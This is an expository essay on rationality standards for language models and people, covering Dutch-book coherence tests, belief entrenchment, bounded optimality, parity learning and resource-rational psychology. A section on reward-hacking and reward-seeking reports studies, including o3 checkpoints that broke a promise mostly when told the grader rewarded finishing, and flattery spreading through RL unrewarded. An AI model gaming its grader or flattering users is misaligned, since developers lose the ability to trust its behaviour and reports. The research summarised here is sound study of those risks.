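No finite set of answers, whether 14 or 365,100, can violate the logical induction criterion. But a logical inductor must eventually defeat bettors like the one in these experiments. If a forecaster stayed incoherent over an endless series of such questions, the bettor would gain without limit and never risk a loss. Each part of that argument is worth checking.

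The bettor has to be efficient. A linear program with 14 events and four outcomes is easy to solve, but the number of outcomes can double with each unrelated event added, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* notes that checking an arbitrary set of probabilities for coherence is NP-complete. No known efficient bettor can find every Dutch book, but a bettor can exploit a model by repeatedly finding just one kind of mistake.

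The bettor's orders must also vary continuously with prices, but the best portfolio in a linear program can switch abruptly from one bet to another. A simpler trader avoids these jumps. Let g be the price of the wide range minus the prices of the two narrow ones. The trader buys g shares of each narrow range and sells g shares of the wide one, or does the reverse if g is negative. Its profit is always g², so it can never lose. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this design to bet on a sentence against its double negation. At the prices in the worked example, g is 0.0334 and the profit is about a tenth of a cent per set of questions. If a mismatch of that size keeps recurring, the total profit has no upper limit.

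Although the questions are about stocks rather than mathematics, elementary logic already proves that the wide range consists of the two narrow ones. The trader therefore profits in every plausible world without waiting for the market to open.

The incoherence also has to persist. A hundred stock-days cannot establish that it does, but a model with fixed weights will mostly give the same answers if the bettor asks the same 14 questions again tomorrow. So the argument succeeds, although every trained network fails the criterion anyway. The measurements also show how large the failure is and how little the bettor needs to know. This bettor can profit immediately without knowing anything about stocks, whereas one who exploits a wrong price for a theorem has to wait for the proof.

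The 14 probabilities may not belong to one reasoner. Each came from a separate session with no access to the other answers, so no stretch of reasoning contained two conflicting numbers. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into a single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. So for this model and these questions, the incoherence is mostly a property of the trained network, considered as a rule that turns any question into a probability, rather than of the reasoning within a session. This explanation would not excuse incoherence in a logical inductor, because its algorithm sets all of a day's prices together.

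A model can still give coherent answers without memory, because every session received the same 60 returns. Its answers would be coherent across 14 separate sessions if it always worked out the four range probabilities in the same way and then added up the ones it needed. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to reason through related events before they answer.

### Why training leaves the gap, and how to close it

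*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves that even a network with the lowest possible log loss can be exploited, because log loss scores each forecast separately. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a certain claim and half from an author who denies it, and each has a recognisable style. The best prediction gives the claim 70% after a prompt whose style makes the first author 70% likely, and 30% after one whose style makes the second author 70% likely. A bettor can use the second prompt to buy a share that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents, then use the first to sell it for 70 cents, keeping 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

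A perfect Bayesian predictor of text would give these answers, because style is evidence about who is writing. Incoherence across wordings is therefore evidence against treating a model's answers as one Bayesian's opinions about the world, but not against computational Bayesianism as a theory of text prediction. The effect also appears in practice. When the paper compared a Russian yes-or-no question with an English true-or-false version, the average guaranteed profit was 0.064 for Qwen2.5-7B. Style is a less likely explanation for the stock results, where the prompts differed only in the event.

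*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty. A developer can generate related questions automatically, compute the profit from the model's answers and adjust the weights to reduce it, without knowing any correct answers. By de Finetti's theorem, the penalty reaches zero only when the answers satisfy every law of probability that applies to those events. Answers can satisfy a list of separate rules, like that of Paleka and colleagues, and still violate other laws. Andrews stresses that a coherent forecaster can still have terrible beliefs.

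*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* shows how training for coherence can go wrong. In its first training experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned yes-or-no facts, with a penalty for the profit a bettor could make from inconsistent answers across negations and question formats. The typical profit from negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But two of the four runs achieved the lower profit by sacrificing accuracy, with answers at chance level on questions that required a chain of inferences. One kind of collapse was answering 50% to everything, which satisfies the negation rule perfectly. This would fail badly on the four stock ranges, so a richer set of events rules it out. The other was giving confident, consistent answers regardless of the facts, which no coherence test can detect.

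Adding an accuracy penalty, for wrong probabilities on known facts, to the betting penalty mostly solved the problem. Over ten runs with both penalties, the profit from negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 with neither, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83%. The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not help with conflicts between formats. The betting penalty was essential for those, reducing the average profit from 0.116 to 0.041. At 7 billion parameters, one run in four still collapsed with the same settings.

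These experiments also test, on a small scale, the idea that a training run resembles a logical inductor. If it did, ordinary training should gradually make the probabilities of claims and their negations consistent. A thousand steps of training on facts alone raised accuracy from 55% to between 83% and 86%, but the profit from negations did not fall. It was 0.237 before training and 0.331 or 0.282 afterwards, in the two experiments. The log-loss account predicts this result, although a thousand steps on a small model is a short trial. Rewarding accurate forecasts may work better. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real events reduced violations of the 2024 consistency checks, although the training did not target them.

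### Changing one's mind by thinking

Dutch books test the probabilities that a model states at one time. Another test examines how its beliefs change while it reasons. A logically omniscient Bayesian would not change its beliefs through reasoning alone. A logical inductor may, but in the long run the direction of the change is not easy to predict.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for predictable changes with a regression:

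change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × belief before + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and a belief of 50% doesn't change on average. After one step of reasoning, a belief of 80% then rises to 83% on average, and a belief of 20% falls to 17%. Over five such steps, a belief of 70% would rise to about 82%.

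The score detects only one kind of predictable change, so a slope of zero does not mean that changes are unpredictable. For example, a model whose probabilities always rose by ten points would have a slope of zero and a large β₀.

He and his colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, all of which are now well behind the leading models. The questions came from forecasting websites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and from decisions about which papers to accept at a machine learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers gave them no special instructions, told them to think critically, or told them to argue only for their existing belief.

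With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The three negative slopes all came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, which is odd if the score measures entrenchment. The average slope per step of reasoning was 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on the Reddit questions. In debates about forecasts, some slopes were positive and others negative. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall. DeepSeek R1, which had been trained through reinforcement learning to reason, showed less entrenchment than the other models.

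On forecasting questions, larger slopes went with worse accuracy. On the fitted line, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and a slope of 0.04 to one slightly worse. He and colleagues could not demonstrate the same link for conference papers. The link helps distinguish between two possible explanations for a positive slope, that the final belief is too confident or that the initial one was too cautious. If a model starts at 60% on claims that are true 75% of the time and reasons its way to 75%, the change is predictable but also an improvement. The forecasting results favour overconfidence, at least for these models.

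### Reading beliefs with a judge

The models did not state these probabilities themselves. He and colleagues gave the written reasoning to a judge model, usually GPT-4o, which filled in a probability for each step. A natural worry is that errors by the judge created the positive slopes, but random error in the first reading has the opposite effect. If the judge happens to read the first belief too high, the change to the next reading looks too low. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true first beliefs and τ that of the judge's errors. If the errors are independent, the measured slope is

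(β₁σ² − τ²)/(σ² + τ²).

With σ at 20 percentage points and τ at 5, a true slope of zero would appear as −0.06. Random error in the later reading adds scatter but doesn't bias the slope. If the judge misreads both beliefs by the same amount, the error doesn't affect the measured change and only pulls the slope towards zero. These errors therefore can't explain why 51 of 54 slopes were positive, and the true slopes may be larger than the measured ones.

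The judging setup has two more serious problems. First, the judge was told to report its own belief as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how persuasive the reasoning is. A one-sided argument could move the judge steadily in one direction even if the model's own answer would have stayed the same. Second, the judge was told to base each probability only on the text up to that step, but it received all the steps at once and had already seen how the argument ended.

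If that knowledge leaks into the earlier readings, it pushes the slope up. Suppose first beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, reasoning changes them unpredictably with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's reading of the first belief moves a fifth of the way towards the later one. The true slope is zero, but the measured slope is

(0.8 × 0.2 × 10²)/(20² + 0.2² × 10²) = 0.04,

which is about the average that He and colleagues found for forecasts. The larger slopes on the other two subjects would need a bigger leak or bigger changes of mind.

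He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of two people and three other models, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. This agreement makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's readings are idiosyncratic, but it doesn't rule out a leak from later text, because the people did the same task and could also have looked ahead. Showing the judge each step without the text that follows would remove the leak. Asking the model itself for a probability at each step would also avoid relying on the judge's interpretation.

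## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Under bounded optimality, incoherent or drifting beliefs are faults only if another program on the same machine would have achieved a better result. A chess program can hold contradictory estimates of a position and still be bounded-optimal, as long as no other program that fits in the machine's memory would win more games with the same time limit.

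### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare bounded optimality with three other standards, and chess shows how they differ. A perfectly rational player makes the best move at every instant, and finding it takes no time. A calculatively rational player eventually arrives at the move that was best when it started thinking, though this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. For each move, a metalevel-rational player selects the calculations that lead to the best choice within the time limit. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality this way, so metalevel rationality leads to the same regress. A bounded-optimal player runs the program with the best expected results of all those its machine can run. That program may control its thinking by a crude rule, such as always looking six moves ahead.

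The formal definition starts with an agent function, f, which assigns an action to every possible history of observations. An architecture, M, is a machine that runs a program, l, one time step at a time. At each step it takes in the latest observation, updates the program's internal state and produces an action, which may be "nothing yet" while the program is still working. Running l on M therefore produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). An environment, E, determines what the agent observes and how the world responds, and a utility function, U, scores the history that results. The value of a program is

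V(l, M, E) = U(the history that Agent(l, M) produces in E).

If there are several possible environments, V is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among all the programs that M can run, a set written L_M:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E) over l in L_M.

Perfect rationality maximises the same quantity over all agent functions, including those that no program could produce in time. An exhaustive chess search would pick ideal moves if it had unlimited time, but in a timed game it loses on the clock before it finishes searching, so it does not produce the ideal agent function.

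A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Russell and Subramanian do not identify which one plays the best tournament chess.

### Ten seconds for two questions or ten

Suppose a machine has 10 seconds for a quiz that is equally likely to have two sums or ten, and it scores a point for each correct answer. A fast method takes 1 second per sum and is right 70% of the time. A slow method takes 5 seconds per sum and is right 95% of the time. The machine can spend a second counting the sums first, or it can start answering immediately and notice when it reaches the end.

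| Program | Score with ten questions | Score with two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow method until time runs out | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Count, then use the remaining 9 seconds as well as possible | 6.3 | 1.65 | 3.975 |
| Fast method on every question | 7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Fast method on every question, then redo one slowly if there is time | 7 | 1.65 | 4.325 |

Counting the questions loses on both quizzes because it takes time. With ten questions, it uses up the time for one fast answer, and with two, it leaves 9 seconds, which is too little for two slow answers. The last program determines the length of the quiz without spending extra time, by finishing it.

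No combination of these methods beats 4.325. To score more than 1.65 on the short quiz, a program must use the slow method on both questions from the start. It has no information yet about the quiz's length, so it would do the same on the long quiz and score 1.9 there too.

A perfectly rational agent would answer every sum instantly and average 6. A calculatively rational one could use the slow method on all ten sums and finish 40 seconds late. If deciding how to think used no resources, a metalevel-rational agent would know the length of the quiz and average 4.45. The bounded-optimal program is the best available, even though it scores 1.65 on the short quiz, where 1.9 was possible. That lower score allows a higher one on the long quiz, so looking at the short quiz alone could make the program seem mistaken.

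### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simulated machine that reads zip codes and drops letters into bins. The machine has 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act on the best answer it has so far or reject the current letter.

They proved that a single network is the best program if the deadline is known in advance, or if each second of delay reduces the value of the answer by the same amount. When letters arrive at random intervals, a sequence of networks can do better. A quick network runs first, so that the machine has some answer if the next letter comes early, and slower networks then improve on that answer. At six letters a minute, the rate at which both designs did best, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.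 The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular. The 7% figure depends on the assumed relationship between accuracy and running time, but the reason for running a quick network first doesn't depend on that assumption.

Finding the optimum was feasible because there were so few choices. An optimal sequence can always run its networks in order of increasing accuracy, which leaves 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. Dynamic programming, a standard method, finds the best of them in roughly a million steps.

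### Programs that only need a faster machine

The exact optimum can change with any small change in the hardware, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

Here kM is the machine sped up k times, n measures the complexity of the environment, and V\* is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity. A constant speed-up is enough for l to match the best program on the original machine. A second version of the definition uses average value instead of worst-case value.

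Under the average version, the always-fast program in the quiz does not qualify, because it scores 4.2 on any faster machine and so never reaches 4.325. The always-slow program qualifies because, on a machine four times as fast, it gets through eight of the ten questions and averages 4.75. On the original machine, it scored less than half as much as the always-fast program. The property therefore picks out programs that would do well on faster hardware, but these may do poorly on the hardware at hand.

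Its main use is in building universal programs, which work whatever the deadline turns out to be. Such a program runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the deadline is 7 seconds. The 8-second program is at least as good as any that finishes within 7, and the stages through 8 take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes them in 3.75 seconds. A fourfold speedup is always enough, because the last stage needed is less than twice as long as the deadline, and all the stages together are less than twice as long as the last. The program still needs a signal to stop, either a warning that the deadline has come or a target for the quality of the answer.

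### Weights as a program

Bounded optimality can be applied to a neural network by treating its layout as the architecture and its weights as the program. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible programs, and training searches among them. If the search succeeds, the trained network computes the best function that its layout allows on its training distribution. When the score is log loss and the layout is large enough to compute the posterior predictive, that function is the posterior predictive, so bounded optimality and computational Bayesianism make the same prediction. The two theories differ when the layout is too small.

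Russell and Subramanian also considered learned programs. They assumed a learning procedure that finds, for each running time, a method within ε of the best one, and estimates each method's quality to within ε_q. They proved that, with high probability, a program assembled from these methods falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε_q. For neural networks, the assumption that training gets close to the best method is doubtful.

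### Parity, which transformers can compute but rarely learn

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd number of ones. Anyone can work it out by flipping a switch at each 1. Parity is a severe test of the prediction because someone who knows all but one bit of a random string can still only guess. Guessing gives a log loss of one bit per string, while the best program has a loss of zero.

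*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for strings of every length. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of 101 bits, it is 1 for "what is the first bit?", about 8 for "are most of the bits ones?" and 101 for parity. In a one-layer transformer, it grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the length. But the paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity, with ordinary attention and position numbers of a practical size. Bounded optimality therefore predicts that one-layer transformers will fail on long strings and that large enough four-layer ones will succeed.

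The second prediction is wrong in practice. By 2022, researchers had built a transformer for parity by hand and found that training did not produce the same solution. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) traced the difficulty to the isolation of good solutions. They proved that weight settings close to one that computes parity usually compute a much less sensitive function.

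If a transformer that outputs +1 or −1 for parity is always right and is wide relative to its depth, then changing its weights very slightly in a random direction changes its output on long enough strings by at least about 1 in average squared terms. The change would be 1 if the network instead output 0 every time, which gives no information about parity. Training adjusts weights in small, noisy steps, so it is unlikely to reach such weights or stay there. This claim about training is plausible but not part of the theorem.

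A later paper, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026), goes further. It proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has many strings on which no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, so the paper concludes that parity is unlearnable at those lengths. The same conclusion applies to the function that returns the first bit, but Hahn and Rofin report that transformers learn that function well. The result may therefore hold only for inputs far longer than any used in training.

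At practical lengths, whether training succeeds depends on details that are not in the definition of bounded optimality. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained transformers on parity with a fixed training budget. On 18-bit strings, a network given 2,400 examples reached 99.3% accuracy on the training strings but 53.7% on new ones, so it had memorised its data. With 80,000 examples, accuracy was only 50.6% even on the training strings. Training worked best with 8,000 examples. The number of examples was the only difference between these runs, which shared the same layout, task and best program.

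Parity is easy for some other layouts. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one in which information travels one position per step. After training on 16-bit strings, it computed parity without error on strings of up to a million bits, taking one more step than there were bits. A transformer that can write out its working has a similar advantage, and is in effect a different machine from one that must answer at once. If it writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends only on the previous result and the next bit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), drawing on Hahn and Rofin's results, explains that the good settings are then much less isolated.

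A defender of bounded optimality could count the training procedure as part of the machine and say that the network runs the best program training can reach. But this predicts nothing without a separate account of what training can reach. A more promising revision would treat the noise of training as a defect of the machine, so that it can't reliably run programs that require very precise weights. Hahn and Rofin's theorem would then rule out programs that compute parity on long strings. But the revised theory would make a real prediction only if we could use it to calculate, from a measured level of noise, the string length at which learning fails.

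### Which environment, and whose score?

A program is bounded-optimal only relative to an environment and a score, and for a language model neither is obvious. In the quiz, the fast-then-redo program is best for an even mix of long and short quizzes. If it is then used only on short ones, it scores 1.65, while the always-slow program would score 1.9. The always-slow program becomes the better choice overall once short quizzes make up more than about 95% of the mix. Likewise, the best possible network in training can be outperformed by another in use.

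Optimality in training also doesn't determine what a network does on other inputs. Two programs that agree on every string of up to 50 bits but disagree on longer ones are equally good if training stops at 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers that had learned a majority task kept at least 96.8% accuracy on one set of longer strings, while those trained on a bounded version of parity did not generalize to longer strings. Bounded optimality gives no reason to expect either result.

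The score is a harder problem after reinforcement learning, because what the grader rewards may not be what the developer wants. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means taking unintended actions that score well, as when a game-playing program steered a boat in circles to collect points. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would score well and acting on it. A model that considers faking a test result, concludes that the grader would notice, and does the work honestly is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

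If we take the grader's score as the utility, bounded optimality predicts reward-hacking wherever cheating earns the highest score the machine can reach. It does not predict reward-seeking, because when the grader rewards exactly what the developer intends, a program that follows the developer and one that follows the grader take the same actions, and both are optimal. Only a change of environment can show which one training produced.

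Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made such a change by altering what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

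The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the copies is more informative than either rate. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow during training, while the relative influence of other authorities changed little.

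The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Limited capacity might break the tie between the two kinds of program. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which each answer either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to one training environment. The more varied the environments, the more likely reward-seeking is to become dominant, even if it starts out very rare. This result assumes that reward-seeking scores better at first and carries over between environments, while local skills hardly carry over at all. One reader of the post argued that the model should also account for the capacity that skills take up, since a single strategy that works everywhere needs less than a separate skill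 for each environment. This bounded-optimality argument suggests that a small machine with many tasks should favour general strategies. It does not favour reward-seeking in particular because, as another comment points out, arithmetic is also useful nearly everywhere.

### Why the best behaviour may not spread

The bounded-optimal program is the same wherever training starts, but the result of reinforcement learning depends on the starting point, because training strengthens behaviours that the model already shows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule: in each batch of training, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to π · Ā, where π is the fraction of answers that show it and Ā is its average advantage, meaning how far those answers score above the others. A behaviour with an advantage of 2 that appears in 1% of answers gains 0.02 units, while one with an advantage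 of 0.5 that appears in 20% gains 0.10. The inferior behaviour grows five times as fast at first, and may become established before the better one is common enough to matter. In the report's training runs, starting frequency and advantage together predicted the changes better than starting frequency alone.

Behaviours can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads if it tends to occur with success. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and flattery appears in 12% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones. If training raises the share of right answers to 90% and changes nothing else, flattery rises from 10% to 11.6% of all answers, although no grader rewarded it. In the paper's experiments on language models, estimates from the equation closely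 tracked the measured changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These accounts predict the path of training from quantities that researchers can measure during training, without needing to know the optimum.

### A ceiling and a direction

Bounded optimality gives firm limits on what training can achieve. If a proof shows that no setting of a network's weights computes a function, no amount of training will produce it. The theory also predicts that the best achievable score should not fall as networks grow, because a larger network can usually compute the same function as a smaller one and leave the rest of its capacity unused.

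That direction holds only for the score and environment that define the optimum. The larger models in BayesBench forecast film ratings worse, which does not contradict the theory because nobody had trained them for that task. Even on the training task, the best achievable score can rise while the actual network stops improving, as happens with transformers on parity.

Predicting a particular answer requires much more, because someone would have to identify the best program for the machine and then show that training found it. Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program for a mail sorter because they had only 40 networks to arrange and knew the speed and accuracy of each. Nobody can yet do either step for a language model.

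## Resource-rational analysis: weighing accuracy against the cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis applies the idea of bounded optimality to one kind of problem at a time. Researchers put a price on computation and look for the procedure with the best balance of result and cost, which is much easier than finding the best program for a whole machine. Psychologists developed the method to explain how people think, and Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set it out in five steps:

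1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Posit a set of procedures the mind could use to approximate that solution, what they cost, and what extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure with the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where they disagree, revise the problem or the assumed procedures and costs, then repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

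The third step maximises

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

over all the procedures h that the brain can carry out. The cost depends on how long the procedure runs, how much mental capacity it ties up, and λ, the value of a unit of that capacity for a unit of time if the person used it for something else. This price lets researchers study one decision on its own, because it stands in for everything else the person could have been thinking about.

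Resource-rational analysis extends the psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis of 1990, which predicts behaviour from people's goals and surroundings, with as few assumptions as possible about their mental limits. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) added those limits by borrowing bounded optimality from AI. A theory of this kind specifies a machine, a utility function and the environment to which the machine has adapted. The theorist then works out the best program for the machine and compares its behaviour with a person's, without assuming that the person optimises anything.

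Russell and Subramanian wanted to design good agents, so they saw a program that fell short of the optimum as one to improve. Psychologists study minds that already exist, and use the gap between optimal and actual behaviour to learn about those minds. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a tool for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

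### The value of one more thought

Savage's problem of betting on a remote digit of π shows how to price a computation. Suppose that naming the digit correctly wins $10. A guess is worth $1 on average and the computed answer is worth $10, so computing the digit is worthwhile if it costs less than $9. In general,

value of computation = expected value of the best choice after the computation − value of the best choice now − cost of the computation.

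In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) similarly uses the value of information to analyse reasoning about one's own reasoning. The value of information is the most a person should pay for an observation before deciding. The π calculation relies on a 10% probability for a digit that is already logically determined, so the theory needs an account of logical uncertainty.

A step of thinking may be useless by itself but valuable as the start of a longer line of thought. Researchers handle this with a metalevel decision process, which treats thinking as a series of choices. Its states are the reasoner's possible beliefs. In each state, the reasoner either performs a computation, which has a cost and leads to a new belief, or stops and takes the action that looks best. The optimal policy maximises the expected utility of the final action minus the total cost of the computations. Callaway, van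 Opheusden and colleagues (2022) model planning this way in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*. In their model, each mental operation helps build a tree of possible futures.

### How many samples should a driver take?

*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) applies this kind of analysis to quick decisions, such as whether to drive to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. Suppose the driver's experience implies a 70% chance that the bridge is faster. The driver doesn't know that number but can imagine particular days, each with a 70% chance of being one when the bridge is faster. The driver imagines k days and takes the route that is faster on most of them.

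With three samples, the majority favours the bridge with probability 0.784. The driver therefore chooses the faster route with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.614. If a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, subtracting the cost of the samples from the probability of a right choice gives the following values.

| Samples | Accuracy | Value at 0.012 per sample | Value at 0.02 per sample |
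|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.575 | 0.535 |

The driver should take three samples at the lower cost and only one at the higher cost. Even unlimited sampling would raise accuracy only from 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss, to 0.7, and the first sample provides 40% of that gain.

The second sample shows why looking one step ahead can mislead. Suppose the driver has imagined one day, and the bridge was faster. A second day will either agree or produce a tie, so it cannot improve the choice on its own, and its value of computation is −0.012. But two more samples raise accuracy by 0.034 at a cost of 0.024, so a driver who considers only the next sample would stop too early. People may also look only one step ahead. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by the economist Xavier Gabaix and colleagues in which a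 one-step rule correctly predicted people's suboptimal searches for information.

The best amount of thinking also depends on which procedures are available. At 0.02 per sample, one sample is best among the fixed numbers in the table. But a driver who keeps sampling until one route leads by two draws 3.4 samples on average and does slightly better, with a value of 0.569 instead of 0.560. The predicted amount of thinking more than triples, for a gain so small that the driver would need thousands of trips to notice it. We should therefore expect experience to bring people near the best trade-off without necessarily leading them to the best procedure. (When Vul and colleagues averaged over every strength of belief, flexible stopping rules and fixed ones needed nearly the same number of samples.)

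In their own analysis, the drawback of sampling is lost time. Suppose a person has 100 seconds to make as many choices as possible and earns $1 for each right answer. If acting takes one second, choosing at random earns $50 on average. If drawing a sample takes another second, a person who draws one before every choice has time for only 50 choices and must get them all right to earn $50. Sampling is worthwhile when it is quick compared with acting. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

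### Testing the theory on people

People seem to use few samples. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the Bayesian answer, but the guesses varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes. The guesses could also vary because people have had different experience with cakes, but in other studies, repeated guesses by the same person had independent errors, which fits sampling better.

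Planning experiments compare people with an optimum more directly. In work that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and planning time, though they agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Both figures can hold because, as in the airport example, quite different amounts of thinking can have nearly the same value. Callaway and colleagues later tracked people's mouse movements as they planned, and found that the optimal model broadly fitted their behaviour while no single simple rule did. People also deviated from the model in systematic ways, which the researchers suggest might come from still unidentified mental limits.

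In a more impressive success, the theory predicted a strategy before anyone had looked for it. A computer searched for good procedures for choosing among several bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until the player clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the search produced a rule that psychologists had not described before. The player looks only at what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first one that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this rule specifically in the problems for which it is optimal.

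Anchoring is a more disputed case. People's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to the number they started from, which psychologists usually treat as an error. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, propose that people stop adjusting when further accuracy isn't worth the time. In their model, the mind repeatedly considers a small random change to the estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value is more plausible.

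In a simplified version of the model, an estimate starts 40 units too low, and each adjustment removes a tenth of the remaining error on average. Each unit of error left at the end carries a one-point penalty. If each adjustment also carries a one-point penalty, the best choice is to make 14 adjustments and accept a remaining error of 9. If the penalty per adjustment is two points, the best choice is to stop after seven, with an error of 19. The bias should therefore grow as the penalty for taking time increases. Lieder and colleagues tested this prediction in an experiment and concluded that anchoring may reflect a rational use of limited time.

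The mechanism is still uncertain. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. This result counts most against the older idea that people adjust steadily but stop too soon, since random adjustments can go either way. Many theories also share the prediction about time pressure. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 99 people repeated past choices more often when they had to hurry, and few, if any, theories of limited reasoning would predict the opposite.

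The theory's predictions can also be wrong by a measurable amount. In one common experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. The points and timing determine how much evidence they should gather before answering. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than this. This contradicts both the optimal model and the popular view that people think too little.

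### Costs chosen after the fact

A theorist can easily make the optimal model fit the dots experiment by supposing that people hate making mistakes more than the points imply. Changing the assumed cost of a sample can likewise make different choices optimal for the driver. Among policies with a fixed number of samples, drawing three is optimal if each costs between 0.011 and 0.017, and drawing one is optimal from there up to 0.08. Anderson kept assumptions about mental limits to a minimum to limit this flexibility. Limits are as hard to observe as goals, and every extra one makes a model easier to fit to any behaviour. Resource-rational analysis has researchers revise the costs whenever the model fails, although Lieder and Griffiths allow them to stop with a mismatch once they have made reasonable attempts to model the limits from the evidence.

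As with the house sale, the best protection is to estimate the cost of thinking from one problem and use it to predict behavior in another. If the cost per sample makes three samples optimal for the airport trip, the driver should draw only one for a choice with 60 to 40 odds. If the driver draws three again, the model is wrong about the cost, the available procedures, or the assumption that the driver chooses the optimal one.

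Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends keeping the assumption of optimality when a model fails, and compares this with the discovery of Neptune. Uranus strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's law. They kept the law, inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found it. On this view, when people's behavior departs from an optimal model, researchers look for a limit that would explain the mismatch, add it to the model, derive a new optimum, and look for the next mismatch.

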